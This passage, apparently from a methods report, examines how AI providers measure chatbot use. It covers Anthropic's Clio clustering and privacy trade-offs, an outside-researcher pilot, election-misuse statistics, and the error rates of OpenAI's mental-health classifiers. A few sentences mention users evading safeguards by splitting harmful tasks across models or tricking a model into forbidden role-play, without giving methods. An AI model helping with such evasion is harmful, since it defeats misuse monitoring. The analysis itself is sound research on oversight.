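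By contrast, Clio placed most of the 763 synthetic requests for advice on academic cheating in clusters about cheating, fraud or manipulation, because their purpose was explicit. A count of such clusters would include students who ask how to avoid detection but miss many who paste in their homework. Tamkin and colleagues also note that people can hide their intentions by splitting a harmful task across several requests to different models.

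Clio's minimum cluster size can hide rare uses. Suppose the minimum were 50 conversations and a sample of 1 million contained 120 about hidden gambling. Clio would report them if k-means put them all in one cluster, but would drop them if k-means split them into three clusters of 40. Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small, which keeps the conversations in the results but can mix different activities. It also plans to raise the minimums substantially, which will improve privacy but hide more rare uses.

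Clio is better at revealing uses that a safety team hadn't thought of than at ruling out uses the team fears, because the absence of a cluster doesn't show that nobody uses Claude in that way. A summary may have left the use out, k-means may have placed it in a larger group, or the audit may have removed the description. People who want to avoid detection can also disguise their requests.

### Studying people without asking them

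Users whose conversations enter a Clio study have not specifically agreed to take part in it. The July 2026 privacy policy lists research on the societal impacts of AI among the uses of personal data and allows Anthropic to publish aggregated findings. According to ConductAtlas, the policy's legal basis for research other than model training is scientific research and legitimate interests, not consent. By contrast, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says people choose to join surveys and interviews.

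The objection is that users have no say in what a study examines. A user might let researchers count her cooking questions but not her confessions about her marriage, and removing her name does not give her that choice. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants, however well it protects their identities.

Anthropic replies that understanding how people use AI benefits the public and helps the company prevent harm. It published Clio's methods and limitations so that users would know about the system, and released information about common uses even though competitors could benefit. Before publication, the team consulted civil society organizations, whose comments led it to expand the tests in different languages and explain the privacy safeguards more clearly.

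Asking permission for every study also has a practical drawback, because it would bring back the selection problem that affects donated chats. An easy opt-out would give users more control and would probably distort the sample less than asking everyone to opt in, but it would still be hard to tell how many of the people who opted out were using the assistant in the hidden way being studied.

Publishing the results of such research can also harm a group even if nobody can identify its members. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss elder care. That seems harmless, but the same comparison could link speakers of a minority language to gambling or illegal drugs. Employers or officials might then treat all of them with suspicion, including those who have never used Claude.

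The 2024 version of Clio did not support analysis by location, which ruled out some comparisons of this kind. Anthropic now says that it counts a disclosure about a group as a privacy harm if the group is small enough for the disclosure to expose its members, such as a single recognizable religious congregation. It does not count patterns in large, anonymous populations, because studying them is the purpose of the research. It leaves other concerns about groups to the design and approval of each study.

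This distinction makes sense if privacy means only that nobody can learn a particular person's secret. It doesn't address stigma, which can spread to everyone in a group regardless of what they do. Larger minimum cluster sizes won't help either, because a finding based on more people is more convincing. Before Clio runs a comparison, whoever approves the study would have to decide whether it is worth making.

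## Anthropic Insights in 2026: what outside researchers could and could not conclude

Anthropic's researchers chose the questions for the first studies with Clio. On August 26, 2026, after renaming the tool Anthropic Insights, Anthropic (2026) announced a pilot in which three outside teams chose the questions. Each team designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and saw only group-level results. No researcher can check these results against the chats. The same limitation would apply to a study that counted a hidden use, which none of the teams set out to do.

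| Team | Product | Subject | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | Claude.ai | How people divide work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | Claude.ai | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Claude Code, a programming tool | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

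### Who controlled what

The contracts let each team decide its research questions and publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The teams had about 60 days to analyze their results. Anthropic then read their drafts and asked for some corrections to how they described the tool's methods.

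Anthropic drew the samples, ran the software, paid for the runs and had the final say on which results to share. It also chose outside research teams it already knew and trusted. Others can check part of the work, because Anthropic published the same aggregated results that the teams received, but they can't draw a new sample or see what was in a cluster missing from those results.

The samples left out business accounts and companies that use Claude through their own software. METR's sample was also limited to people who had agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data. Someone who uses Claude Code for a secret purpose may be less likely to agree.

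### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's staff read every open-ended cluster before sharing it. Anthropic says it kept the vast majority of clusters about misuse and redacted only those that described how users got around its safeguards. It told the teams which clusters it had changed and why.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford paper by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), gives a different impression. It states that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations, which did not comply with its usage policies. A reader could conclude that all the remaining conversations complied, but Anthropic had left most of the violations in.

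Losing 4% of conversations hardly affects an estimate for a common use, but it could make an estimate for a rare use badly wrong. If the 4.28% applies to Stanford's whole sample, it is about 10,700 conversations. A use that appeared in 0.1% of the sample would account for only 250 conversations, and all of them could be in the affected clusters. Conversations in which people trick Claude into forbidden sexual role-play are especially likely to be in those clusters, because a description of what the person did might also explain how they did it.

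### Questions that nobody could check

In an Anthropic Insights study, Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, much as a person answers a survey. The wording can change the answers, just as different survey questions about companionship produced figures of 4% and 27% for US adults. A badly worded question can produce plausible categories that misdescribe the conversations. Survey researchers can ask a few respondents what they thought a question meant, but in an Anthropic Insights study nobody can open a chat to check the categories against it.

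Anthropic's researchers deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams could not do the same, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations.

WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's ordinary traffic, and some questions that worked on it produced misleading categories on Claude data. Suppose Claude answers a question correctly for 95% of creative chats but only 70% of work chats. In a test set of 80% creative and 20% work chats, it would be right 90% of the time. In a study with those proportions reversed, its accuracy would fall to 75%, and the researchers would see no sign of the drop.

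Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets entirely because it "strongly suspected" that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. The redaction figures for Oxford don't include this facet. Staff noticed the problem because the results looked wrong, so they might have missed an error that produced believable results.

Shao and colleagues describe their tests in more detail. For each facet, they labeled ten random WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. With the first version of the prompts, the model matched 56% of the human labels. The researchers then revised the prompts until it matched all of them.

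A perfect score on ten conversations is weak evidence. Even if the conversations had been new, the score would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. The researchers had already used these ten to fix the prompts, so the true error rate could be higher still. A second set of hand-labeled conversations would have been a fairer test.

The team also ran its facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. It measured this with normalized entropy:

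H<sub>norm</sub> = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub> / log K

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of conversations in category i, and K is the number of categories. The result is 0 if every conversation falls into the same category and 1 if they are spread evenly. The facet for how much is at stake in a task scored 0.75. This shows that the facet separated conversations into groups, but not that it put them in the right ones, since a program that assigned categories at random would score close to 1.

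### Facets that invent problems

In its guidance for the teams on how to read their results, Anthropic warned, among other things, about facets that require a judgment about every conversation. It gave the example of a facet about the user's attitude toward running, where Claude might decide that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running because reading is a stationary activity.

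The same thing could happen in a study of emotional dependence. If researchers ask, "What sign of emotional dependence on Claude does this conversation show?", Claude might describe a user who asks for a soup recipe and adds "thanks, you always help" as relying on the assistant for reassurance. The table shows what might happen if Claude could answer "nothing notable", using an invented sample of 10,000 conversations, of which 100 show real dependence. It assumes that Claude recognizes 90 of those 100 and wrongly finds a sign in 2% of the others.

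| Version of the question | Conversations given a sign of dependence | Share of the sample | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to say "nothing notable" | 10,000 | 100% | 100 |
| With a "nothing notable" option | 288 | 2.9% | 90 |

Researchers might never see a result of 100%, which would be easy to dismiss, because Anthropic Insights would split the 10,000 answers into clusters, such as one about seeking reassurance over everyday decisions. A cluster containing 12% of conversations could look like a real finding. The extra option removes most of the error, but the estimate is still almost three times the true 1%. Anthropic also suggests using a separate classifier to select relevant conversations before clustering them.

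### Harsh descriptions

Cluster descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. Anthropic prompts Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior, and Claude tends to name even minor problems. Anthropic gives the examples of ordinary legal guidance described as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats described as "overconfidence".

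This bias helps a team looking for dangers, which would rather examine a harmless cluster than miss a harmful one. But a cluster's name tends to reflect its most worrying conversations, so it can mislead anyone who treats it as a finding about everyone in the cluster. A cluster named for people hiding affairs from their partners might consist mostly of people who feel guilty about a crush. For a stigmatized use, such a name could add to the stigma.

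### Feelings, behavior and time

The 94% accuracy that Tamkin and colleagues reported applies to topics, not to users' emotions or Claude's behavior. This matters most for the Oxford study, which examined both emotions and behavior. Its early results link Claude's warmth to more positive users, and Claude's refusals and disagreement to users who push back. The link to pushback is easy to believe, but the link between warmth and positive users could come partly from the labelling, because a model that reads a cheerful exchange may call both sides warm. Researchers could test this by having one model read only the user's messages and another read only Claude's.

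The Oxford team also found that states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to each other in much the same way as in a separate study of web browsing. This similarity gives the labels some outside support, but it can't show how common each state is.

METR had a better check. It asked Claude how long tasks would have taken without AI, then compared the estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, but correlated estimates can still be wrong. If three tasks took one, two and four hours and Claude guessed two, four and eight, the correlation would be perfect, but METR would greatly overstate the time saved. Such a bias would distort METR's comparison of newer and older models less, because it would inflate the savings from both.

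### Were over half of the conversations consequential?

Stanford's best-known result is narrower than Anthropic's announcement of the pilot suggested. Anthropic wrote that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. The paper's figure is 56% of "assessable" conversations, which excludes the 34% of conversations that contained no task to assess. The share of all conversations is therefore about 0.66 × 56%, or 37%.

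The paper's abstract contains a similar slip about another result. It reports that Claude actively taught in 67% of conversations, but the main text gives this as a share of assessed conversations only.

The consequential-task facet followed Anthropic's guidance in some respects. It used fixed categories, and Claude could answer that a conversation contained no task. Before choosing one of four levels, Claude had to consider, citing evidence from the chat, whether the result was reversible, who would see it and how much harm an error could do.

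The published accuracy figures don't apply to this facet because it measures stakes, not topics. Claude often has to guess what happened after the chat. A user who asks for a contract may sign it the next day or may be doing a class exercise. If Claude rated one in five of the less serious tasks too high and made no other errors, the true share among assessable conversations would be 45%, not 56%. The test on ten conversations does not rule out an error of that size.

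The definition is also broad. A task counts as consequential if it affects people outside the user's organization, is difficult to undo or could cause serious internal losses, so an email to a customer could qualify. The highest level, which covers irreversible tasks and those with major public, financial or legal impact, included 12% of assessable conversations, or about 8% of all conversations.

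Comparisons between subjects are more reliable than the overall share, as long as Claude makes similar errors in each subject. Shao and colleagues scored the four levels from 0 to 3 and calculated an average for each subject. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average, at 2.14, and academic coursework the lowest, at 1.06. A general tendency to exaggerate would raise both averages without necessarily changing their order.

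This scale was designed for work, so it is a poor way for a safety team to decide which hidden uses matter. Personal health and lifestyle guidance scored only 1.19, partly because private tasks that affect only the user tend to score low. But a student who cheats or a person who hides an eating disorder may have a lot at stake.

### Five conversations about elections

Anthropic also used the tool for its own research before the November 2026 US elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.002% included requests that broke Anthropic's election rules.

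The sample was 250,000 random US conversations from September 21 to 27, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). The 0.002% is therefore about five conversations.

With so few cases, chance matters a great deal. If the expected number of violations in a sample is μ, the probability of finding exactly k is

P(k) = e<sup>−μ</sup> μ<sup>k</sup> / k!

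This is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. A 95% confidence interval excludes the values of μ that would make the observed count surprising. If μ were 1.6, the chance of finding five or more violations would be only 2.5%, and if it were 11.7, the chance of finding five or fewer would also be 2.5%. The interval for the true rate therefore runs from 1.6 to 11.7 per 250,000 conversations.

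| Subject | Published share | Conversations in the sample | 95% confidence interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | about 14,375 | 5.66% to 5.84% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | about 1,275 | 0.48% to 0.54% |
| Violations of election rules | 0.002% | about 5 | 0.0006% to 0.005% |

The highest plausible rate of violations is about seven times the lowest, which means that 100 million conversations could contain anywhere from about 650 to about 4,700 violations. If a second sample of the same size contained ten violations, Anthropic could not tell whether the true rate had risen. To estimate a rate this low to within about 20%, Anthropic would need around 100 cases, which would require a sample of nearly 5 million conversations.

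The 0.002% may be an upper limit. Anthropic reported that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations, and EconoTimes describes that figure as the top of a 95% confidence interval. If so, the sample probably contained about 15 such requests rather than 25, though rounding would allow for anywhere from about 6 to 25. If Anthropic also reported an upper limit for violations, it may have found only one or none.

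These intervals cover only sampling error. If Claude wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 50,000 as a violation, that alone would produce five.

The misuse rate also depends on the denominator. Five violations are 0.002% of all conversations but about 0.4% of those about elections, so misuse seems 200 times as common when only election conversations are counted.

Data from one week in September are also a poor guide to November usage. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. The share about elections or voting had grown about tenfold. If violations had stayed at 0.4% of election conversations, they would have risen to about 0.02% of all conversations. Anthropic says misuse remained rare, which would still be true at that rate.

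Most users wanted information, but those voting in judicial races or on ballot measures were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) also found that users sought information rather than recommendations, but it relied on another set of data released by Anthropic, so it isn't a fully independent check. Other hidden uses may also be seasonal, and a study of cheating conducted in July, for example, would miss most exams.

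### Categories for counting, clusters for describing

Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common a use is, and open-ended clusters for learning what it involves. One reason is that two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Claude might summarize the chat of Marta, the bakery worker with secret gambling losses, as a question about gambling in one run and about honesty in marriage in the next. The gambling cluster would shrink though nobody's behavior had changed. Someone comparing clusters from April and June could mistake this for a trend.

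Clustering also assigns each conversation to only one cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several subjects. If one in 50 of those included a hidden use as a secondary subject, clustering could miss that use in 0.2% of all conversations. If clustering had found the same use in another 0.2%, the true share would be twice the estimate.

With a fixed category, researchers first write a definition, such as "The user mentions hiding gambling from someone", and Claude decides whether each conversation fits it. The result for one conversation doesn't depend on what other people wrote about. A conversation can count toward several categories if researchers ask a separate yes-or-no question about each. Because the definition stays the same, researchers can estimate how many errors to expect by comparing Claude's answers with human labels on chats they are allowed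 to read.

The result still depends heavily on how the category is defined. Anthropic's broad category for politics contained about 11 times as many conversations as its narrow one for elections, and either figure could have appeared in a headline about political use of Claude. Counting by fixed categories also misses any use that nobody thought to define. A safety team could therefore start with clusters, write a category for any worrying use it finds, count that use in a new sample, and then cluster the matching conversations to see what people were asking for.

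## OpenAI's classifiers: counting mental-health emergencies on ChatGPT

A safety team counting suicidal conversations already knows what it is looking for, so it can start with a fixed category instead of clustering. In OpenAI's studies, the classifier is a language model with written instructions for deciding whether a message or conversation fits the category.

In October 2025, OpenAI used this approach to estimate how many ChatGPT users each week show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. All three are far rarer than homework help or recipes, so even a small rate of labelling errors can make the counts badly wrong.

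### Labels without readers

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of everyday use, gives the clearest account of OpenAI's general method. The researchers sorted messages by topic and purpose without reading them. Suppose a user called Daniel describes losing his job and then writes, "I don't see the point of any of this anymore." One model removes names and other personal details, and software separates the message from his account. Another model reads the message with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation and picks a label from a fixed list, and the researchers see only that label. Without the earlier messages, the model could mistake Daniel's remark for a complaint about a tedious spreadsheet.

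The topic classifier gives each message exactly one of 24 labels. Daniel's message might count as personal reflection, but if he had added the same sentence to a request for help with his résumé, the whole message would probably count as writing. A topic's share of messages therefore can't show how many people are in distress, and measuring that requires a separate yes-or-no question.

The researchers linked usage to outside employment data to compare occupations, and released results only for groups of at least 100 users. A similar rule would make rare emergencies hard to report for small populations. If 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a country would need about 143,000 active users to reach 100 such users.

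### Where people and classifiers disagree

Chatterji and colleagues could not check the labels against the ChatGPT messages, so they tested the classifiers on WildChat. A blog critique, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that the test used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.46 for topic and only 0.13 for interaction quality, or how satisfied the user seemed. It was weakest where labellers had to guess a user's state of mind, which labelling distress also requires.

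A separate paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), studied conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its classifier distinguished work, coursework and personal use well (kappa 0.82). A second classifier identified "expressing", which means sharing views or feelings without asking for anything. It found most of the real cases but also wrongly counted requests that included personal disclosure. The researchers therefore treated their figure for expressing as a noisy upper limit. A classifier for emotional reliance could make the same mistake with a user who mentions feeling lonely while asking for a recipe.

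How often people and a model agree also depends on which conversations they label. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers judged whether WildChat conversations had completed the user's task, using a sample with equal numbers of conversations that a model had labelled complete, partly complete and incomplete. One researcher agreed with the model on 52% of them and the other on 39%. Weighting the same judgments by how common each label was in the full dataset raised the figures to 72% and 81%, because the easy, common label then counted for more. A high overall agreement rate can therefore hide poor performance on the rare conversations that a safety team cares about.

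### A survey and labels for the same users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab checked their labels another way, by comparing them with what the same users said about themselves. They built 25 classifiers for emotional cues. Five broad ones covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 covered narrower signs, such as affectionate language, and ran only if a related broad classifier had detected something. This saved computing time, but the narrow classifiers couldn't catch anything the broad ones missed.

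The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. In November 2024, 4,076 users answered a voluntary pop-up survey. Of these, 2,333 came from a random sample of voice users, and 1,743 were "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared only on the website, so it missed people who never used the website.

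Only about 400 users had both answered the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English, which the classifiers required. Their survey answers broadly agreed with the classifiers' labels. Users who said they considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection, sought support or attributed human qualities to it in a larger share of their conversations.

The survey and classifier results matched less closely on how power users differed from others. Power users gave similar survey answers to other users and were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. But the classifiers found emotional cues more often among power users, in some cases more than twice as often. Power users may not think of their own behavior as emotional, or the people who answered the survey may have differed from those who ignored it. Some classifiers also label ChatGPT's behavior rather than the user's,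 such as the "pet name" classifier, which detects ChatGPT calling the user "honey" or "sweetie".

The team also ran a 28-day experiment, which 981 people completed with their informed consent. Participants who were lonelier at the start had more emotional cues in their conversations, but the researchers did not see a similar pattern for people who reported more emotional dependence or problematic use early in the study. Measuring emotional reliance from text may therefore miss people who feel dependent on a chatbot but don't write as if they are. The evidence is limited because many participants had assigned topics and might have talked differently on their own.

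Emotional use was also very unevenly distributed. Most power users triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few triggered them in more than half. An average across all conversations would describe neither group well.

### The October 2025 estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives each estimate as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages.

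| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* quotes health organizations that say psychosis changes a person's thinking, beliefs and perception, and that mania can involve grandiose ideas, high energy and little need for sleep. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so frequent or friendly use alone does not qualify.

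The 0.15% share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The share of users with any sign of suicidal thoughts should therefore be higher than 0.15%, but OpenAI did not publish that figure.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the shares correspond to roughly 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million each with signs of suicidal planning and emotional reliance. These add up to nearly 3 million, but OpenAI warns that some users appear in more than one category. If the overlap were complete, the total would be 1.2 million.

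The published shares also suggest that a few messages can be enough to put a user in a category. In mid-2025, ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages a week. If 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, those users averaged about four such messages a week. Because the published shares are rounded, the average could be anywhere from about two to six.

These are weekly figures, so they don't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share of users who show signs of suicidal planning is somewhere between 0.15% and 7.8%. It would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, and 7.8% if different people did so each week and everyone used ChatGPT all year.

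### Signs in a chat and people in a crisis

OpenAI counted signs of mental-health emergencies in conversations rather than diagnosing users. Even a perfect classifier would undercount people in crisis, because some users who are planning suicide never mention it. They may stay silent because they fear that the chatbot will call the police or that a relative will read the chat.

A classifier can also detect signs of a crisis when the user isn't in one. A novelist may write in the voice of a character who hears messages from the television, and a nursing student may paste in a case study about mania. A mother may ask what to do about her son's suicidal plans. Her conversation matters to a safety team, but she is not the person at risk. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how its classifiers treat such cases.

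The estimates also can't show whether ChatGPT causes distress, because some of its users would have suicidal thoughts or symptoms of psychosis even if it did not exist. To learn whether ChatGPT makes distress better or worse, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use it.

### How false flags outnumber real cases

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, a classifier that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of users, but its sensitivity would be zero.

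Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity screens 1 million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) show signs of a mental-health emergency. It would find 1,350 of them and miss 150. The number of false flags depends on its specificity, which is the share of the other 998,500 users it correctly leaves unflagged.

| Specificity | Real cases flagged | Others flagged by mistake | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
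| 99.99% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99% | 1,350 | about 10,000 | 12% |

Even with a specificity of 99%, about seven out of eight flags would be wrong, because people without a mental-health emergency far outnumber those with one.

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it had to trade off precision, the share of flags that are right, against recall, or sensitivity, the share of real cases that are flagged. It accepted some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

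The harm from a false flag depends on how OpenAI handles the conversation. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to safer models, and a novelist whose chat was moved by mistake might barely notice. If employees read every flagged conversation, each mistake would expose someone's private writing. Among 800 million users, the classifier with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 8 million a week.

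### Correcting the count

If researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can correct its count. The flagged share includes both real cases and mistakes:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 99.9% specificity, the classifier in the example flags 0.235% of users. The formula gives (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.15%, which is the true share.

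The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. Suppose OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning were the share of users its classifier flagged, and the classifier's sensitivity were 90%. The table shows how the corrected estimate would change with specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.167% | 1.3 million |
| 99.99% | 0.156% | 1.2 million |
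| 99.95% | 0.111% | 890,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 440,000 |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0 |
| 99.8% | Below zero, which is impossible | – |

A drop of 0.15 percentage points in specificity would be enough to reduce the corrected estimate from 1.3 million people to zero. Lower sensitivity would raise the estimate. If the classifier found 45% of real cases instead of 90%, the estimate would roughly double, because each case it found would represent about two real ones.

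The last row also shows a limit on the classifier's false-positive rate. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of users who weren't suicidal, it would flag about 0.2% of all users even if nobody were suicidal, which is more than the 0.15% OpenAI reported. So if OpenAI didn't correct the 0.15% for classifier errors, specificity must be at least about 99.85%. The true share could still be anywhere from close to zero to well above 0.15%, depending on how many cases the classifier missed.

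OpenAI's announcement omits its classifiers' sensitivity, specificity and precision, the number of users or conversations analyzed, and any margin of error. OpenAI calls the shares "estimates" but doesn't explain whether it corrected them for false positives. Outsiders therefore can't apply the formula or tell whether the shares still need correcting.

### From messages to users

If the classifier judges messages one at a time and flags anyone with at least one match, false flags add up, as they did in the count of Prolific workers who had ever used ChatGPT on a study. If each user sends 26 messages a week and errors are independent, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one message in 52,000 to keep the share of users wrongly flagged that week below 0.05%.

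Errors probably cluster within users, so this overstates the risk. A novelist working on one book may trigger the classifier 50 times, which adds 50 false positives to the message count but only one to the user count. But heavy users still have more chances to be flagged by mistake, so a measured difference in distress between heavy and light users could be partly an error. OpenAI could reduce this problem by judging whole conversations or by requiring several matching messages, though requiring several would miss people who mention a plan only once.

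### Clinicians checked the replies

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health and primary-care clinicians. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 of its models' responses to serious mental-health situations and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the prevalence estimates, because the clinicians were judging ChatGPT's replies, not whether users were psychotic or suicidal.

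Even for replies, the clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% is modest once chance is accounted for. If two clinicians each approved half the replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If each approved 80%, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair.

Clinicians also confirmed that OpenAI had chosen sensible areas to focus on, and the company reviews its definitions with outside experts. These checks make it more likely that the categories describe real clinical concerns, but they don't show how often a classifier applies the categories correctly.

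OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the three areas. The updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines in 91% of the suicide and self-harm tests, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the results don't show how often such conversations occur or how well the classifiers find them.

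### How OpenAI could measure the errors

Measuring specificity directly would take a very large sample. Among 10,000 users with no signs of suicidal planning, a classifier with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about ten, and one with 99.95% specificity about five. Chance alone could produce that gap of five users, yet in the table above the difference between the two specificities halves the estimated number of people.

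Having clinicians check only flagged conversations would be much cheaper. If they reviewed 400 and found that 57% were correctly flagged, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Multiplying the share of users flagged by 57% would give the share the classifier had correctly identified. Researchers would still need to estimate how many cases it missed, for example by having clinicians write realistic conversations and checking how many the classifier flagged.

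Reviewing real flags means reading what people wrote in a crisis, which automated classification is supposed to avoid. OpenAI could ask users for permission afterwards, but those who agreed might be recovering better than those who refused. It could also ask volunteers to donate their chats and complete a standard questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, then compare their answers with the classifiers' labels. This would test the labels against people's own reports of distress instead of another reader's impression.

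Public conversations can't fill the gap unless the sample is large. If 0.15% of conversations showed suicidal planning, the 149 WildChat conversations that Chatterji and colleagues used would probably contain none. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that 100,000 WildChat samples gave it a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behavior that occurs about 0.003% of the time. It also reports that rates of undesirable model behavior in WildChat predicted the rates in real ChatGPT traffic surprisingly well. But that analysis concerned mistakes by models. People in a crisis may also have avoided a service that published their chats, or written less openly there.

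### Criticism and later figures

Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the day after OpenAI published the estimates, the New York Times ran an opinion article by Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024. Adler objected that OpenAI had released the rates without any from earlier months. Without those, nobody outside the company could tell whether these conversations were becoming more or less common.

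News coverage often made the estimates sound more certain or more severe than they were. City AM's *ChatGPT* described 0.15% of users as showing "routine suicidal thoughts" or emotional overreliance. OpenAI had counted explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent within one week, which need not be routine. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gave the same user counts but included OpenAI's warnings that the numbers were rough and the categories overlapped.

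OpenAI warned that the estimates could change substantially as it refined its definitions and methods, and that later measurements might not be comparable to earlier ones. A small change to a classifier could look like a change in people's mental health. If specificity fell from 99.95% to 99.9%, the flagged share would rise by about 0.05 percentage points, equal to a third of the published figure for suicidal planning, even if users wrote the same messages. To show a real trend, OpenAI would need to run the same classifier on old and new conversations.

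OpenAI now publishes regular data on everyday use in *Signals individual data* (2026). The October 2026 update covers messages through September and breaks them down by topic and purpose. It includes a share for "expressing" but no series for psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional reliance. The expressing share can't substitute for these because it includes people who share opinions or good news and leaves out a suicidal user who asks for advice.

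A change of method can affect the trend even in these everyday figures. Chatterji and colleagues picked one message from each sampled conversation. An early-2026 version of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that Signals samples messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight and changes some of the reported shares. Like the earlier study, Signals leaves out deleted conversations, so a count based on the same sample would miss chats about suicide that users had deleted.

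### More context for the classifier

A classifier may judge a message better if it knows more about the person who wrote it. Daepp and Slaughter (2026) found this in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, a study of 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Their categories included schooling, paid work, leisure and personal care. Personal care covered physical and mental health, sleep, fitness and grooming. The classifier did substantially better when a model first summarized several of a user's conversations and then used the summary to label each one. It reached a kappa of 0.74 against the labels that two human reviewers agreed on. Household tasks and personal care together were the main use for fewer than 10% of users, but that figure leaves out people who mostly use Copilot for something else, such as homework, and may also ask it about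 depression.

The same approach might help with mental health, where one strange message means less than a change over several weeks. Someone who writes about secret messages in the news may be drafting a thriller, and earlier chats about chapters and characters would make that clear. But the software would have to build a profile of each user, including people who never mention their mental health. Daepp and Slaughter removed personal details before the analysis, limited access to themselves and deleted the conversations afterward. They also excluded countries with fewer than 50 users. But reviewers still had to read and label real conversations to test the classifier, including 756 in the final check.

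## Google's Urania: usage summaries with differential privacy

Minimum group sizes, such as the 50 users per country in the Copilot study, make it harder to single anyone out, but not impossible. Suppose a provider reports a topic only if at least 50 people raised it, and someone already knows that 49 particular people did. If the topic appears in the report, a 50th person must have raised it. *CALLIOPE* (2026), which proposes another way to summarize AI conversations privately, warns against relying only on clustering and dropping small clusters.

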